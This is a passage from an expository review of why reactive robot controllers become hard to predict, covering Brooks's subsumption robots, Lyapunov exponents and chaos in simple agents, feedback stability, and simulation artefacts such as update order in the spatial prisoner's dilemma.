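Hartley and Pipitone also tried letting behaviours communicate only through the world, as Herbert's did, but found this useful in only a few cases. Very similar states of the world could mean different things depending on the context. For example, an aircraft may be at the same height above the runway just after take-off and just before landing, but it should climb in the first case and descend in the second. They also found that ranking behaviours as higher or lower was sometimes artificial, and that a low-level behaviour sometimes ought to override a higher one. Wooldridge's model allows such overrides by giving lower layers priority,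 but it still requires a complete ranking.

Arnold (1989), in *Experiences with the subsumption architecture*, had run into some of the same trouble with a simulation tool built to examine the architecture's strengths and weaknesses. The issues included duplicated code, how to divide a problem into layers, and the complexity of large systems.

By 1990 Brooks's group had made two changes to the design that bear on these complaints. A new programming language grouped the finite state machines into behaviours and prevented any behaviour from accessing another's internals. The group had also dropped the long time constants of the 1986 design, so a message now blocked a wire for only two clock ticks, about 0.08 seconds on most of the robots. A subsystem therefore had to keep sending messages to stay in control. Hartley and Pipitone's criticism thus applies most directly to the older form of the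 architecture.

### Genghis, the six-legged walker

Genghis is the best evidence that adding subsystems can go well. It was a robot about 35 centimetres long, weighing a kilogram, with two motors on each of its six legs. Brooks (1989), in *A Robot that Walks; Emergent Behaviors from a Carefully Evolved Network*, describes how he built its controller in eight steps and left the existing machines unchanged at every step. Adding up the finite state machines he describes gives these totals:

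| Step | Machines added | Total | What the robot could now do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand up | 12 | 12 | Hold a standing position |
| Simple walk | 20 | 32 | Walk without sensing the ground |
| Force balancing | 12 | 44 | Ease off a leg that presses too hard on the ground |
| Leg lifting | 6 | 50 | Lift a leg higher after it has met resistance |
| Whiskers | 2 | 52 | Lift the front legs higher before they hit an obstacle |
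| Pitch stabilization | 2 | 54 | Sag less when the body tilts forwards or backwards |
| Prowling | 2 | 56 | Walk only when something moves nearby |
| Steered prowling | 1 | 57 | Follow a slowly walking person |

No machine contains an instruction to move the body forward. One machine sends out triggers that lift the legs in a sequence, such as three at a time every 1.2 seconds. Whenever a leg is up, a second machine swings it forward and a third puts it down. Another machine adds up the swing angles of all six legs, counting forward as positive, and moves the legs to bring the sum back toward zero. When one leg swings forward, the sum rises, so this machine moves the other legs back slightly. Those legs are on the ground, so pushing them back moves the body forward.

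Some added layers made the robot steadier. Brooks had it walk over an obstacle 5 centimetres high and recorded its body tilt for 12 seconds. Force balancing reduced the standard deviation of the forward and backward tilt from 3.592 to 2.325, and pitch stabilization reduced it further to 1.921. The sideways figure fell from 0.624 to 0.451 with force balancing and then stayed about the same. An added subsystem can therefore make one aspect of an agent's behaviour more regular, and so easier to predict, even though it also creates more possible interactions.

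Pitch stabilization was necessary because force balancing had a side effect. When the body tilted steeply, the front or rear legs carried more of the weight. Force balancing responded by lifting those legs slightly, which made the robot sag and tilt further. This loop ran through the robot's weight, so no wire in the diagram represented it. Brooks fixed it by adding two machines that inhibit force balancing when the tilt is large. This kept to his rule of only adding, but repairing every side effect this way adds more subsystems, each of which may have side effects of its own.

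The figure of 57 machines also overstates how varied Genghis was. Eight designs, each repeated for all six legs, account for 48 of the machines, and the whole network contains only about 16 different designs. Genghis's task also made mistakes easier to recover from. A leg that lands badly gets another chance in the next cycle, 2.4 seconds later, whereas Herbert had to pick up a can before it could bring it home.

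Brooks wrote in 1990 that debugging such robots had not been very difficult, because anyone could see at a glance how the robot was interacting with the world. But in the same article he listed problems that researchers had to solve soon, including how to combine more than about a dozen behaviours so that they cooperate productively. The robot Herbert already had over 40 behaviours, so Brooks evidently did not think it had solved this problem.

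### Hannibal: 1,500 processes in three layers

A later six-legged robot from the same laboratory, Hannibal, had 19 motorized joints, over 100 sensors and eight computers. Ferrell reports in *Robust Agent Control of an Autonomous Robot with Many Sensors and Actuators* that its controller had about 1,500 simple processes running in parallel. They formed only three layers: one for sensors and motors, one for walking on flat ground and one for rough terrain. Ferrell wrote and tested all the code on the robot rather than in a simulator. Hannibal walked over rough ground, and when Ferrell disabled sensors or a whole leg, it detected the failures and compensated for them.

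Ferrell concluded that the subsumption approach scaled well, since Hannibal still ran in real time despite its large number of processes. This shows that the controller was fast, but a fast controller can still be hard to predict. Hannibal also walked, which would have been unlikely if nobody could debug its 1,500 processes, so it is also evidence that its builder could keep the interactions under control.

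The way Ferrell arranged the processes probably explains much of this. Each leg had its own controller and worked almost like a small separate robot. The legs exchanged messages, and a priority scheme settled conflicts between them. Every motor had a single agent that received all requests for it and granted one by fixed priority, so engineers knew where to look for conflicts over a motor.

Hannibal, like Genghis, grew mainly by adding legs and sensors per leg, more than by stacking layers. Ferrell noted that a complete planetary mission would need higher levels above the existing three, for navigation and other tasks, and expected that engineers could add them. Hannibal's success is therefore weak evidence of what happens when each new layer depends on a long series of layers below it.

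### The ten-layer rule of thumb

Wooldridge offers a rule of thumb: builders can produce effective agents with small numbers of behaviours, typically fewer than ten layers, but find it much harder with many layers, because the interactions become too complex to understand. He cites no experiment for the figure. It is a summary of experience, and it roughly agrees with Brooks's "more than a dozen". Whether the robots bear it out depends on what one counts:

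| Agent | Layers | Smaller units | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock collectors | 6 | 6 rules | Near-optimal in many simulated situations |
| Genghis | 8 | 57 machines | Walked over rough ground and followed people |
| Herbert | About 14 planned | Over 40 behaviours | No flawless retrieval on record |
| Hannibal | 3 | About 1,500 processes | Walked over rough ground, even with failed parts |

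The layer counts in the table all fit the rule, but no limit on the number of smaller units fits the results, since the agent with by far the most units was a success. In Wooldridge's model, every rule is a layer. If every machine in Genghis also counted as a layer, the robot would have more than five times as many layers as the limit allows.

Four agents with different tasks, builders and hardware can't establish a threshold. The lack of successes above ten layers may also partly reflect a lack of attempts. During the 1990s many robot builders moved to designs that combine reactive control with a planner, so few people went on to build systems with many purely reactive layers.

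Gat and Ferrell also had stakes in the outcome. Gat, who writes of an apparent "capability ceiling", had developed one of the competing designs, ATLANTIS, and Brooks had supervised Ferrell's thesis. Neither account looks dishonest, and Gat acknowledges that Herbert's task was harder, but each chose which robots to compare and what to count as success.

On balance, the record supports a weaker claim than the rule of thumb, and the number ten has no special significance. Builders found large reactive controllers hard to extend when the layers depended on each other's internal details or when the task was a long chain of different steps. They had much less trouble with many similar subsystems that affected each other in only a few known ways.

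### What a proper test would need

A proper test would vary the number of subsystems while keeping the task, surroundings and hardware the same. This is difficult because builders normally add subsystems to make an agent do more. Experimenters could instead divide the same abilities among more or fewer subsystems, or add subsystems that the task does not require and see what they disrupt. They would also have to vary separately how many subsystems affect each other and whether higher ones override or advise lower ones. Otherwise, they could not distinguish the effect of the number of subsystems from the effect of their arrangement.

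To measure predictability, the experimenters should ask engineers who know the design to predict what each addition will change before it is made, and then score the predictions. They should also record how often an addition breaks something that worked before. Success rates alone would not be enough, because a robot that always fails is perfectly predictable.

By the usual statistical standards, such a test would need about 200 runs of each design to tell a success rate of 80 per cent from one of 90 per cent. Comparing 3, 6, 12 and 24 subsystems, each connected in two ways, means testing eight designs, or about 1,600 runs. That would have been a huge effort with the robots of 1989, but it is feasible in simulation today.

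No experiment of this kind seems to have been published. The closest work is about how to organize subsystems, not how many an engineer can manage. Many builders of reactive agents held that every part of the agent must be active all the time, and some rejected hierarchy because it creates bottlenecks. Joanna Bryson examines that position in *Hierarchy and sequence vs full parallelism in action selection*. A simulation to test how many subsystems an engineer can manage would need a good model of the robot's body. If the simulator left out the weight on each leg, for example, Genghis's force balancing would never have made the robot sag.

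## Why can a small change in the design lead to very different behaviour?

A small change in the design can have a large effect even in an agent with a single rule, and such effects have three separate causes. Hartley and Pipitone, however, blamed the subsumption architecture when small changes forced them to redesign their whole aircraft controller.

An agent may be sensitive to its starting state. If someone puts the same robot down a millimetre further to the left, it may be in a different corner of the room a minute later. An agent may also be sensitive to a design parameter, such as the width of a sensor's field of view, and show a different kind of behaviour once the parameter passes a critical value. If an agent switches between subsystems, a tiny difference in one sensor reading may hand control to a subsystem that does something completely different.

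Any change to the design moves the robot slightly off its old path. If the robot is sensitive to its starting state, that difference grows, just as a small difference in starting position would. An engineer who swaps a sensor and sees a new path therefore can't tell from one run whether the sensor matters, because a slight draft might also have changed the path.

### How fast small differences grow

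Take two runs of the same agent in the same surroundings, from starting states that differ by a small distance d(0). The starting state includes everything that affects what happens next, such as the robot's position, its heading and the values in its timers. If the difference grows exponentially, then after t seconds it is

d(t) = d(0)e^(λt)

The Lyapunov exponent λ is the average exponential rate at which two nearly identical trajectories move apart. The difference between them grows if λ is positive and shrinks if it is negative. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026) defines λ as the average growth rate (1/t) ln(d(t)/d(0)), where d(t) is the difference at time t, in the limit as d(0) goes to zero and then t goes to infinity. The starting difference has to be vanishingly small because a real one stops growing when it is as large as the region the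 trajectories move in.

An agent has one Lyapunov exponent for each dimension of its state, and the largest soon dominates how fast the gap between two nearly identical runs grows or shrinks. A positive largest exponent indicates chaos. Chaos in this sense requires no randomness, since both runs may follow the same fixed rules.

The exponent tells us how long a prediction stays useful. Let D be the largest error we can accept. Solving the equation for t gives the prediction horizon:

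t = (1/λ) ln(D/d(0))

The horizon depends only on the logarithm of the starting error, so better measurements help less than one might hope.

### A Pioneer robot under a camera

In *Quantitative Description of Robot-Environment Interaction Using Chaos Theory*, Nehmzow and Walker (2003) estimated the exponent for a real robot, a Pioneer II. It drove around a square arena with smooth, light walls while an overhead camera recorded its position every quarter of a second. In one experiment it followed the walls for 54 minutes. In another it behaved like a billiard ball for 109 minutes, driving until it met an obstacle and then turning away.

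The exponent was about 0.1 per second for wall following and about 0.3 per second for the billiard-ball behaviour. If we accept an error of up to 1 metre, these values give the following horizons:

| Error at the start | Wall following (λ ≈ 0.1) | Billiard ball (λ ≈ 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | 46 seconds | 15 seconds |
| 1 mm | 69 seconds | 23 seconds |
| 0.1 mm | 92 seconds | 31 seconds |

Measuring the starting position ten times more precisely extends accurate prediction by only 23 seconds for wall following and about 8 seconds for the billiard ball. Predicting the billiard ball's position for ten minutes would require knowing its starting state to within far less than the width of an atom.

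Nehmzow and Walker then ran the billiard-ball program in two more arenas, one with an obstruction in the centre and one with an obstruction to the side. The exponent was again about 0.3 in both. They concluded that the program influences the robot's behaviour far more than the surroundings do, which would help designers, who control the program but often can't control the surroundings.

A comparison with an ideal billiard ball gives some evidence that the robot's sensitivity came mostly from the robot itself rather than from the shape of its arena. On an empty, frictionless square table, two balls that start almost alike separate only in proportion to time, so the Lyapunov exponent is zero. A round obstacle makes the motion chaotic because its curved surface spreads the paths apart at each bounce. If the arena's shape had been the main source of the robot's sensitivity, the exponent should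 have been near zero in the empty square and clearly higher with a cylinder in it. It was about 0.3 in both cases.

The positive exponent could have come from noise as well as from the way the robot turned. Wheels slip and sensors misread, so two runs of a real robot separate even when its dynamics are not chaotic, and a calculation based on recorded positions can then give a positive exponent. Nehmzow and Walker also describe the billiard-ball robot as moving randomly. If its program chose turns at random, the effect would have been the same.

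The experiments involved only one robot, two programs and three similar arenas, and Nehmzow and Walker wrote that their results needed further consolidation. The experiments also did not test whether the number of subsystems affects the exponent, so a robot with twice as many behaviours might have a higher exponent, a lower one or the same one.

### When a parameter passes a critical value

A small design change can push a parameter past a critical value, at which point the agent starts to behave in a different kind of way. This change is called a bifurcation. Below the critical value, an engineer may be able to estimate how far adjusting the parameter will shift the agent's path, but those estimates no longer apply above it.

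Bullen and Ranjan (2018), in *Chaotic Transitions in Wall Following Robots*, simulated one of the simplest agents in which this happens. It drives at a constant speed of 1 and has one forward-facing sensor, which measures the distance to the nearest visible piece of wall, up to 4 units. The agent turns right, away from the wall, if the reading is below 3, and left, towards the wall, if it is above 3. The wall is a repeating wave with a wavelength of 10 and an amplitude of 1. Bullen and Ranjan widened the sensor's field of view step by step and recorded the agent's position each time it had travelled one wavelength.

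| Shape of the wall | What happened as the field of view widened |
|---|---|
| Flat | The agent kept a fixed distance at every width |
| Triangle wave | Chaos first appeared at about 68 degrees |
| Square wave | Chaos first appeared at about 90 degrees |
| Sawtooth wave | Slight chaos, strongest at about 107 degrees; full chaos at about 340 degrees |

On the sawtooth wall, the agent became fully chaotic through period doubling. At first, its path repeated with every tooth. Past a critical width, it repeated only every two teeth, then every four, then eight, until it didn't repeat at all. Steve Mesburger and Alfred Hubler, who devised the model, had earlier found the same sequence on a smoothly curved wall.

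For all three waves, the early chaos died down at a width of around 180 degrees and came back at greater widths. On the sawtooth wall, at about 338 degrees, the agent travelled backwards along the wall in loops. Bullen and Ranjan suspect that this looping pattern may exist at every width, in which case the agent's starting position would determine which pattern it falls into.

These values would be hard to guess from the rule. An engineer might even expect a wider view to help, since it gives the agent more information about the wall. The model also has only one rule, so an agent doesn't need many subsystems to be chaotic. In *The bio-inspired chaotic robot*, Rañó proved a similar result for another very simple design, Braitenberg vehicle 2b, in which each of two sensors drives the wheel on the opposite side. Its motion is equivalent to that of a mass in a potential well, roughly a ball rolling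 in a bowl, which can be chaotic.

How much the chaos matters depends on what one wants to predict. At the narrower widths, the sawtooth agent moved chaotically, but only within a narrow channel along the wall, so one could predict that it would follow the wall but not its exact trajectory.

In this idealized model, the agent can change its turning rate instantly, the wall does not physically stop it, and the sensor has no noise, so the angles in the table don't apply to any real robot. But the result limits how widely Nehmzow and Walker's conclusion about surroundings applies. With the same program and sensor, Bullen and Ranjan's agent was regular along a flat wall and chaotic along a jagged one. Nehmzow and Walker used three nearly identical arenas, so they could not have seen such a difference.

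Groups of real robots have critical values too. *Analytical Swarm Chemistry* (Vega, Mattson and colleagues, 2025) studied robots with a single sensor that detects only whether another robot is in view. Each robot drives forward at constant speed, turning one way when it detects another robot and the other way when it doesn't. With suitable settings, the robots formed a rotating circle, which the researchers call milling. With other settings, the same rule produced a lopsided ellipse, a clump of collided robots, or several separate groups. The researchers counted six kinds of outcome in all.

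Vega and colleagues simulated each combination of settings ten times and mapped how often milling occurred. Milling filled only a narrow band on the map of the number of robots against the width of their view. Six real robots, with settings taken from inside the band, formed a stable circle. The simulation predicted that seven would also be stable, but the circle of seven real robots gradually broke apart. They attributed this to imperfections in the robots that the simulator leaves out. When a setting is near a critical value, even a small error in the simulator can make it predict the wrong behaviour.

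The same robots were much easier to predict under a different rule, which made them back away when they saw another robot and turn on the spot otherwise. They spread out evenly in every real trial, and in simulation they did so at any speed and turning rate. Robots with identical hardware and equally simple rules can therefore differ greatly in how sensitive they are to their settings.

*Self-propulsion in the 1D swarmalator model* (2026) tracks the exponent in a simulated swarm as the members' own speed changes. Each member moves and keeps an internal rhythm, and the movement and rhythm affect each other. In a swarm of 100, the largest exponent was zero or negative at some speeds and rose smoothly above zero at others. Its exact size depended on the simulation's time step, so the paper uses only its sign. The size was hard to determine even without sensor noise, so Nehmzow and Walker's figures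 of 0.1 and 0.3 are best treated as rough.

### When a tiny difference changes which subsystem is in control

A switch between subsystems can turn a tiny difference into a large one almost at once, whereas exponential growth takes time. Suppose rock-collecting robots have an obstacle rule that fires when something is less than 30 centimetres away. Two of them pass the same boulder. The first comes within 29.9 centimetres and turns away, while the second comes within 30.1 centimetres and drives on. Within seconds they are metres apart, although their paths differed by only 2 millimetres.

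If both robots had driven straight at the boulder, the difference would hardly have mattered, because the second would have come within 30 centimetres a moment later and turned too. The danger arises when a robot only just reaches or misses a threshold.

Away from the thresholds, a list of rules makes an agent less sensitive to small differences. For example, a robot does the same thing whether it detects a boulder at 50 centimetres or at 60. In the notation of Wooldridge's model, the function from percepts to actions is constant over large regions and changes abruptly at the borders between them. Each new rule with its own condition can add a border, which is one way that adding subsystems makes small differences matter more often.

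We can roughly estimate how much the number of thresholds matters. Suppose a distance sensor's readings are spread evenly between 0 and 400 centimetres, and two robots' readings always differ by 2 millimetres. The chance that a given threshold falls between the two readings is 0.2/400, or 1 in 2,000. Over 1,000 unrelated pairs of readings, the chance that this happens at least once is about 39 per cent with one threshold and over 99 per cent with ten thresholds at different distances. This overstates the danger for an agent with a priority order, because a threshold has no effect while a higher rule is in control. The estimate also treats the readings as unrelated, but successive readings in a real robot are closely related.

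Switching between subsystems can cause chaos even when each subsystem is fairly simple. *Topological Horseshoe Induced by Periodic Switching Between Non-Isochronous Planar Systems* (2026) describes this as well known for switching that depends on the state of the system. *Self-Control of Traffic Lights and Vehicle Flows in Urban Road Networks* (2008) gives a simple example in which three or more tanks fill up and a single pump can empty only one at a time. The pump switches to a tank as soon as its level passes a threshold. The order in which the pump serves the tanks can be chaotic, even though each part is trivial and nothing in the system is random. The same paper notes that traffic is easy to predict in aggregate but very hard to predict car by car.

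The wall follower's single rule also contains such a switch. When a corner of the wall passes out of the sensor's view, the reading jumps, and the agent can switch instantly from a hard right turn to a hard left turn. Bullen and Ranjan found that some of the agent's bifurcations were border collisions, which occur when its regular path begins to touch a point where the reading jumps.

### One crumb more or less

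A loaded rock-collecting robot drops k crumbs at each place on its way home, where k must be a whole number. In Wooldridge's version, k is 2. A robot following the trail outwards removes 1 crumb at each place, so a round trip that ends with a rock adds a net k − 1 crumbs at each place.

If a programmer changes k from 2 to 1, the gain is zero. The first robot to find a cluster leaves a trail one crumb deep. The next robot removes that trail as it walks out, and no other robot can follow until that robot returns with a rock and lays the trail again. The trail therefore guides at most one robot at a time, however many are searching. When k is 2, the first trail can guide two robots. If both find rocks, they lay four crumbs at each place, which can guide four robots. This number can keep doubling as long as there are enough rocks and robots.

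Suppose a share p of the followers brings home a rock, and the rest lose the trail or find no rock at the end of it. Each crumb that a follower removes then leads to kp new ones on average, so the trail grows only if kp is above the critical value of 1. This product depends on the terrain as well as the program. Hills that cause more robots to lose their way can push p below 1/k, and the trail will then tend to die out even though the rules haven't changed.

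The value of k also affects how long the trail lasts after the rocks are gone. The last column of the table gives the number of fruitless visits before the trail disappears, which is k + 19(k − 1) for a cluster of 20 rocks, one found by chance and 19 by following the trail.

| Crumbs dropped (k) | Gain per productive round trip | Share of followers that must succeed for the trail to grow | Fruitless visits after 20 rocks |
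|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Cannot grow | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | More than 1/2 | 21 |
| 3 | 2 | More than 1/3 | 41 |

Reducing the number of crumbs from 2 to 1 produces a different kind of behaviour, because the robots can no longer recruit each other in growing numbers. Increasing it from 2 to 3 has only quantitative effects. The trail grows faster and survives more failures, but about twice as many robots also go to an empty site when they could be searching elsewhere.

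Steels wrote in his original paper that the trail has to break down more slowly than it builds up, but that how much more slowly does not really matter. This agrees with the growth condition when nearly every follower succeeds. It does not account for misleading trails, which matter little when there is one cluster and much more when there are several.

The robots' trips overlap, although the calculation assumes they don't. In Steels's simulation, the trail thinned at one stage because more robots were following it out than were returning with rocks, and it recovered when the loaded robots came back. With a lower k or a longer trail, the same burst of outgoing robots might have erased the trail while there were still rocks to collect.

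### When feedback cancels differences

Much of the interaction in a reactive agent makes it less sensitive to small differences. A wall follower turns towards the wall when it is too far away and turns away when it is too close, so two such robots that start at different distances from a flat wall end up at the same distance. Nehmzow and Walker call the wall a "physical attractor" and expected that wall following under ideal conditions, such as in a simulation, would have a Lyapunov exponent very close to zero. The exponent would not be negative, because wall following corrects only the robot's distance from the wall, and a robot that starts a metre further along the wall than another stays a metre ahead.

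When feedback acts on the whole difference, the exponent is negative, so the difference shrinks over time and doesn't limit how far ahead the engineer can predict. With an exponent of −0.1 per second, a difference of 1 metre shrinks to 1 millimetre in 69 seconds. Because the prediction improves with time, the engineer hardly needs to know where the robot started.

Feedback must be the right strength to keep a system stable. Suppose a robot corrects its distance from the wall once per second by a fixed multiple g of the error. With g at 0.5, half the error remains after each correction. With g at 1.5, the robot overshoots, but the error still halves. With g at 2.5, it overshoots so far that the error grows by half each time. As g passes 2, the subsystem goes from reducing errors to amplifying them, although its purpose and wiring have not changed.

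Two subsystems that each cancel errors can also amplify them together. Suppose a robot has an error in position and an error in heading, and two subsystems that can act on them. Subsystem A halves both errors but adds twice the old heading error to the position error. Subsystem B halves both but adds twice the old position error to the heading error. Starting with a position error of 0 and a heading error of 1, in arbitrary units, the errors develop as follows:

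| Steps | A acts every time (position, heading) | A and B take turns (position, heading) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 0.5 | 2, 0.5 |
| 2 | 2, 0.25 | 1, 4.25 |
| 4 | 1, 0.06 | 4.5, 19.1 |
| 10 | 0.04, 0.001 | 406, 1,721 |

Subsystem B alone would also reduce the errors to almost zero, so an engineer who tested each subsystem separately would approve both. The fault appears only when they alternate, because each then enlarges the error that the other passes on next.

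A combination of stable systems is not, in general, guaranteed to be stable (*Contraction Properties of the Global Workspace Primitive*, 2023). Stronger conditions on the parts can restore the guarantee. One such condition is contraction, which *Collective stability of networks of winner-take-all circuits* (2011) defines to mean that the effects of a system's initial conditions and of any temporary disturbance fade exponentially fast. A combination of contracting systems remains stable if they are connected in certain ways, within limits on how strongly they affect each other.

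Unstable parts can also combine into a stable system. *Switch System with Stable Period Orbit* (Zhang, 2021) constructs a system that alternates between two unstable modes but settles into a stable, repeating path if it switches fast enough. We therefore can't tell from a subsystem alone whether adding it will make an agent more or less sensitive.

In *GIFT*, Young and Pugeault (2026) measured how well feedback from neural networks stabilizes simulated walking bodies. The networks had learned to control the bodies by trial and error. With one common training method, a humanoid walked well but had an exponent of about 0.19. When the researchers shifted its starting state by one ten-thousandth of a unit, its later movements differed substantially. They suggest this happened because the training reward covered only the height, angle and speed of the torso, so the network was not trained to correct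 differences in anything else.

Young and Pugeault then recorded runs from 128 starting positions, picked the most successful one and trained the network further to return to that run whenever it strayed. The humanoid's exponent fell to about 0.003, and its walking score rose from 920 to 940. The body and the simulated world stayed the same, so the change in sensitivity came entirely from the controller. The extra training had much less effect on networks produced by a second training method. Most of their exponents fell by a factor of 1.5 to 3, and one rose slightly.

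Those other networks also show that a low exponent doesn't mean a network performs well. Before any further training, the humanoid that had learned to walk by the second method had an exponent of about 0.01 but scored only 28, while its counterpart had an exponent of 0.19 and scored 920. Young and Pugeault don't give a unit of time for their exponents, so nobody can compare them directly with the Pioneer's.

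Ordinary training sometimes produces cancelling feedback even when it isn't designed to. In *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (2025), a network trained to navigate mazes had a typical exponent of about −0.004, compared with +0.028 for the same kind of network with random connections. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) describes experiments that disturbed the internal memory of trained networks while they navigated mazes or played simple video games. Most returned to the same repeating cycle, but in two of the games some took a long time to settle. The controllers in both papers are single networks, and none of the experiments varied the number of subsystems.

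Some designers may even want sensitivity. In *Chaotic analysis of embodied and situated agents*, Da Rold (2017) used simulated evolution to produce controllers for small two-wheeled robots. The robots with chaotic dynamics adapted better to surroundings they had not met during evolution. Their exact paths were harder to predict, but an engineer could be more confident that they would cope in a new place.

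## Why do simulation runs of the same design disagree?

A computer that repeats a calculation with the same inputs normally gives the same result, so when two simulation runs of one design disagree, something usually differed between them. Often it is the seed, the number that fixes the sequence of random choices in a run. It can also be the starting state, the order in which the program updates the agents or subsystems, the length of the simulated time step, or rounding. Most of these have a counterpart in a real robot:

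| Difference | In a real robot | In a simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Random events | Wheels slip, sensors misread, a random rule picks a direction | The seed fixes all of these |
| Starting state | Somebody puts the robot down slightly further left | The programmer enters a position or draws one at random |
| Update order | Subsystems act when their inputs arrive | The program has to choose which one acts first |
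| Time step | The control program may have a fixed cycle, but the world has none | The world moves in steps too |
| Rounding | The robot's own processor rounds | The program also rounds the position of every object |

Random events and starting states are mostly part of the agent and its world, and a good design has to cope with them. Update order, time step and rounding are mostly part of the simulator, so a conclusion about the agent should still hold when the programmer changes them.

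Simulation runs of the same design can disagree because they use different time steps. Suppose a wall-following robot steers continuously and reduces its distance error at a rate of five times the current error per second. The real error shrinks smoothly toward zero. A simulator with steps of 0.1 seconds removes half the error at each step, which is roughly right. With steps of 0.5 seconds, it subtracts 2.5 times the error at each step, so the simulated error grows through the same overcorrection as in the earlier wall-following example. This instability comes entirely from the time step.

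Rounding matters most at thresholds. In the number format that most programs use, adding 0.1 ten times gives 0.9999999999999999, so if a robot moves in steps of 0.1 metres, a rule that should fire once it has travelled 1 metre fires one step late. *The Ghost in the Model (and Other Effects of Floating Point Arithmetic)* (Polhill, Izquierdo and Gotts, 2004) examines such errors in two published simulations, one of land use and one of the stock market. In the land-use model, the errors caused trouble where the program compared rounded numbers to decide which branch to run next. *Errors and artefacts in agent based modelling* (Galán, 2009) gives rounding as an example of an assumption that even a model's developer may not know about.

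### A dispute about update order

The best-known case of a result that depended on update order comes from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. A player never does worse by defecting, whatever the other does, but each does better if both cooperate than if both defect.

In 1992 the theoretical biologists Martin Nowak and Robert May put such players on a square grid. Two cooperators get 1 point each, a defector facing a cooperator gets b points, with b between 1 and 2, and every other payoff is 0. In each round, every player plays against its eight neighbours and itself, adds up its points, and copies the strategy of the highest scorer in its neighbourhood. All players switch at the same time. According to the review *Evolutionary games on graphs*, Nowak and May wanted to show that local interaction can sustain cooperation indefinitely. In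 their simulations it did, with cooperators and defectors persisting side by side in constantly changing patterns.

A year later, Huberman and Glance repeated the simulation in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations*, using a grid of 99 by 99 players with a single defector in the middle. When all players switched together, they got the same symmetrical pattern as Nowak and May, with cooperators and defectors still coexisting after 217 generations. They then let at most one randomly chosen player switch at a time, keeping the average number of updates per generation the same. Within about 100 generations, every player was defecting. This happened from every starting state with at least one defector. Huberman and Glance argued that natural populations seldom have a global clock, so simulations of them should not have one.

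Huberman and Glance had tested only one value of b, as Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008) point out in *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*. Nowak, May and Sebastian Bonhoeffer replied in 1994 by considering the whole range of b. Saif and Gade (2009) summarize the reply in *Prisoner's Dilemma with Semi-synchronous Updates*. Cooperation survived one-at-a-time updating for some values of b. The two ways of updating gave similar results for some values and different ones between 1.8 and 2. Nowak and his colleagues also defended the shared clock, arguing that in many species a phase of interaction is followed by a phase of reproduction.

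The range of b from 1.8 to 2 is special because, when everybody switches together, defectors gain ground at corners and lose it along straight borders. A cooperator scores 9 if all its neighbours cooperate, and 1 less for each one that defects. A defector scores b for each cooperating neighbour. At the corner of a block of defectors, a defector has five cooperating neighbours. If b = 1.83, it scores 9.15, which beats every cooperator, so the block grows at its corners. This requires 5b > 9, or b > 1.8. Along a straight border, each player has three neighbours on the other side. The cooperators there score 6 and the defectors 5.49, so the front row of defectors switches to cooperation. This requires 3b < 6, or b < 2.

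If only one defector on the straight border switches to cooperating, the defectors on either side of it gain a fourth cooperating neighbour and score 7.32, while the best cooperator next to it scores only 7. At its next turn, the new cooperator therefore copies a defector and switches back. The change would have lasted if two adjacent defectors had switched at the same moment, but one-at-a-time updating rules that out. Defectors can still advance one by one at corners.

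Real borders are more irregular than this, and cooperation needs much more than an occasional pair. Saif and Gade gave each player a fixed probability of updating at each step. With b at 1.83, cooperation lasted only if that probability was above about 90 per cent. The collapse that Huberman and Glance found therefore also occurs without strict turn-taking.

Whether update timing affects cooperation depends on how players copy each other. In *What Makes the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma Game Sensitive to Asynchronism?*, Grilo and Correia simulated 2,500 players, with 30 runs for each combination of settings. The amount of cooperation changed with the share of players updating together under a rule that sometimes let players copy a less successful strategy, but stayed roughly constant under another common rule that forbids this. In earlier work, they had found that updating fewer players at a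 time increased cooperation in most settings. They also criticize the 1994 reply for presenting its results as pictures of the grid, which makes the size of the effect hard to measure.

Huberman and Glance showed that a striking published pattern depended on the shared clock, and the reply showed that cooperation on a grid does not depend on it in general. Later accounts sometimes report only the first result. *On Long-Term Species Coexistence in Five-Species Evolutionary Spatial Cyclic Games* (2024), a replication of a different grid game, calls the patterns "simple artefacts" of synchronous updating. That description fits the patterns, but it would be wrong to extend it to the broader claim about cooperation.

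For robots, one-at-a-time updating is usually the better starting point. Lerman, Galstyan and Hogg argue in *Mathematical Analysis of Multi-Agent Systems* that a model without a common clock suits robots best because they respond to signals that arrive at unpredictable times. But robots also act on slightly old information. When Huberman and Glance gave their players delayed scores, cooperation rose with the delay, even though the players still switched one at a time. A simulator of Brooks's robot, whose modules share no clock and may act on old messages, would have to approximate both the order of updates and the delays.

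Nobody can tell from a run with a shared clock whether the result will hold without one. Fatès (2014), in *A guided tour of asynchronous cellular automata*, reviews work on grids of simple cells that change state according to their neighbours. He and a colleague tested the 256 simplest rules while lowering the share of cells that update together. The grid's behaviour changed gradually under some rules, abruptly under others as soon as the updating was slightly imperfect, and under the rest only below a critical share. These groups did not match the known classes of behaviour under a shared clock. Fatès therefore recommends checking how well a result holds under different update schemes, since the degree of synchrony in a biological system is hard to measure.

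A simulated world that is too small can also give misleading results. An early study of the Game of Life, a grid of this kind, found that updating cells one at a time made it freeze into fixed patterns. The grids had at most 20 by 20 cells, and later work attributed the freezing to their small size.

### Getting two programs to agree

If details like these matter, a second programmer who works from a published description may get different results without making a mistake. Wilensky and Rand (2007), in *Making Models Match*, describe in detail how this happened to them. They tried to reproduce a simulation by Robert Axelrod and Ross Hammond that takes less than a page to describe. Agents of four colours live on a 50 by 50 grid and either help or refuse to help their neighbours. An agent is ethnocentric if it helps only its own colour. Helping lowers an agent's chance of reproducing by 1 percentage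 point, and receiving help raises it by 3.

Their first version gave too much cooperation and too few ethnocentric agents. Each figure in the table is an average over ten runs:

| Version | Cooperative actions | Ethnocentric agents | Actions consistent with ethnocentrism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.2% | 76.3% | 88.5% |
| First replication | 79.7% | 69.1% | 88.1% |
| After correcting the measurements | 80.0% | 67.8% | 87.0% |
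| Final replication | 76.8% | 74.7% | 88.7% |

Wilensky and Rand first suspected that the disagreement came from the way agents interacted. In the original, each agent decided in turn whether to help its neighbours, while in the replication both members of a pair acted at once. They changed this, got the same results, and proved that it could make no difference. Next they found an error in the measurements. A student comparing the two programs had mistaken a count of the agents that help everybody for a count of cooperative acts. Correcting this made the disagreement slightly worse.

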